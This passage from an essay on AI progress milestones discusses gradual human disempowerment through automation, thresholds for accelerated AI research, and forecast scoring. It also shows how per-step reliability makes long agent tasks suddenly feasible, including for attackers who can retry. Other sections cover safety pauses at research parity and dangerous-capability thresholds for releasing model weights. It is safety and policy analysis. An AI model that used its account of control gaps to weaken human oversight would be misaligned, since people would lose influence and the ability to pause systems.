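4. The leaders of those institutions have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
5. Losses in one area weaken resistance in others. Wealth from automated companies, for instance, can pay for political influence, which can be used to weaken the rules on automation.

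Each step may look reasonable to whoever takes it. If people's share of influence shrank by 3% a year, they would have about 40% of their original share after 30 years, though no single year would look like a disaster. Aligning each AI system with its owner wouldn't prevent this, since the owners themselves would be replacing people.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Pensioners don't work or fight, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. Political rights might therefore survive the loss of economic usefulness. But those rights also depend on officials and soldiers who respect election results, and AI could replace some of them too. No democracy has ever had a population whose work nobody needed, so we have little historical evidence to settle the question.

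Hendrycks and colleagues have a proposal that bears on this danger. A government could give every citizen a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. People could then withhold computing power much as workers can now withhold labour. They would have to get the proposal passed into law while they still had enough influence to do so. There may well be a last year in which that is possible, but nobody could recognize it at the time.

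### What a named point is good for

A defined point can help people act together even if it is somewhat arbitrary. If two companies are each willing to slow down as long as the other does, they need a signal that both can recognize, and "when progress gets dangerously fast" is too vague to be one.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 has something closer to a signal, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met when capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of AI research is a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had no part in METR's investigation of the company, thinks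 METR's report shows that Anthropic has already met it.

METR's confidence interval is consistent with either answer, but Cotra and the company disagree about specific points (a number, a starting period and a cause), and new evidence could change their minds.

Forecasts need defined events too. A standard way to score a forecast is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 gets 0.04 if it arrived and 0.64 if it didn't. People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so nobody can say which score is correct. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them no one can tell which forecasters to trust. Naam could criticize the *AI 2027* scenario in detail only because it included dated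 predictions of the length of task AI would manage.

However, a precisely defined event that anyone can check, such as a particular exam score, may not matter much, and a more important event may be hard to check. As compromises, Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The software milestone is easier to test, but the research milestone matters more, though someone has to decide what "substantially" means.

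A named stage also helps people plan, even if they disagree about how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning for a crisis over Taiwan. Planners imagine that a war has started, ask what they would wish they had, and work backwards, without first agreeing on how likely the war is. A government could do the same for the month in which AI first completes those software projects unaided. It might find that it would need faster ways to repair public computer systems, and that buying them would take three years.

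### Small improvements and sudden consequences

Steady improvement can still suddenly change what AI can be used for. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The agent then completes the task with probability $p^{100}$.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
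| 98% | 13% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

On a chart of reliability per step, the difference between 99% and 99.9% would be barely visible. But on a task of 100 steps that must all go right, an agent at 99% fails almost two times in three, so someone needs to check everything it does. An agent at 99.9% fails one time in ten and can do many jobs with light supervision. If the error rate halves every six months, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 20 months. An agent could also reach the higher level by catching nine out of ten of its own mistakes before they do damage. This is realistic, since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

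How reliable an AI needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. An employer may need 90% or more, but a criminal whose failed attempts go unnoticed can keep trying. At 95% reliability per step, an attack of 100 steps almost always fails, but 500 independent attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Marcus is right that 50% is a low standard for an employee, but such an attacker needs far less. Smooth improvement can therefore make AI dangerous years before it becomes dependable.

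Real tasks are less uniform than this. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, as you would expect if its abilities were uneven. Across a whole economy the change would probably be more gradual than in the table, though it could still be abrupt for one kind of work or one kind of attack.

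### Which cut points change what to do

By the opening section's test, a cut point is worth having only if someone should act differently after it. Human-level AI does badly on this test. Its arrival is hard to recognize, and Kapoor and Narayanan seem right that declaring AGI gives a business or a regulator nothing in particular to do. The term may still be a useful name for a distant goal, but a government that waited for AGI could end up acting only after the dangers had arrived.

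Cotra's milestone of parity in AI research is more useful. It is the point where losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people would. A laboratory past parity would give up most of its progress whenever it switched its agents off, so a safety pause would set it back much more than before. It should therefore decide before parity who can order a pause. But nobody has measured parity, and progress can speed up well before it.

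Cotra estimates how much help researchers must already be getting if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Improving them takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten times. The estimate is very uncertain, and the similar figure from Anthropic's staff polls only weakly supports it. Yet METR also found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic in ETV Bharat, so the pace can apparently double while people are still essential.

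The pace of progress is therefore a better warning sign than parity. If the pace doubles, a company that ran tests every three months should run them every six weeks. The interval should shrink gradually as progress speeds up, so at 1.9 times the original pace it should be about seven weeks. A company that ties its tests to the amount of progress, as Anthropic's 2023 policy partly did, doesn't need a threshold such as doubling. A fixed threshold is useful mainly because outsiders can hold the company to it. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who doubt that AI research will accelerate without limit, want early warning of recursive self-improvement in case they are wrong.

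Thresholds for specific dangerous abilities pass the test most clearly. Hendrycks and colleagues would base policy on three of them: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. For example, a company may want to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. While the model stays on the company's own computers, staff can check who its users are, filter requests about weapons and watch for suspicious behaviour. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the protections and nobody can recall the copies. Skill in virology may increase by degrees, but the company must either publish or not, so it has to decide at what level of skill it won't publish.

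Developers often struggle to tell whether a model has crossed such a line, though they know what to do if it has. But the lines don't combine into general stages. OpenAI's models reached the top rating for cybersecurity more than two months before the company released one rated even High for self-improvement. No one could tell from a single name for the whole period which protections a model needed.

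No test of a model would detect gradual disempowerment. A government would have to track changes in society instead, such as how much of its revenue comes from taxes on wages. It could promise to give citizens a share of computing power if wage taxes fell below a chosen percentage of revenue. That threshold would be arbitrary, but so is a voting age of 18. People's judgement does not suddenly improve at 18, but a fixed age lets officials run an election.
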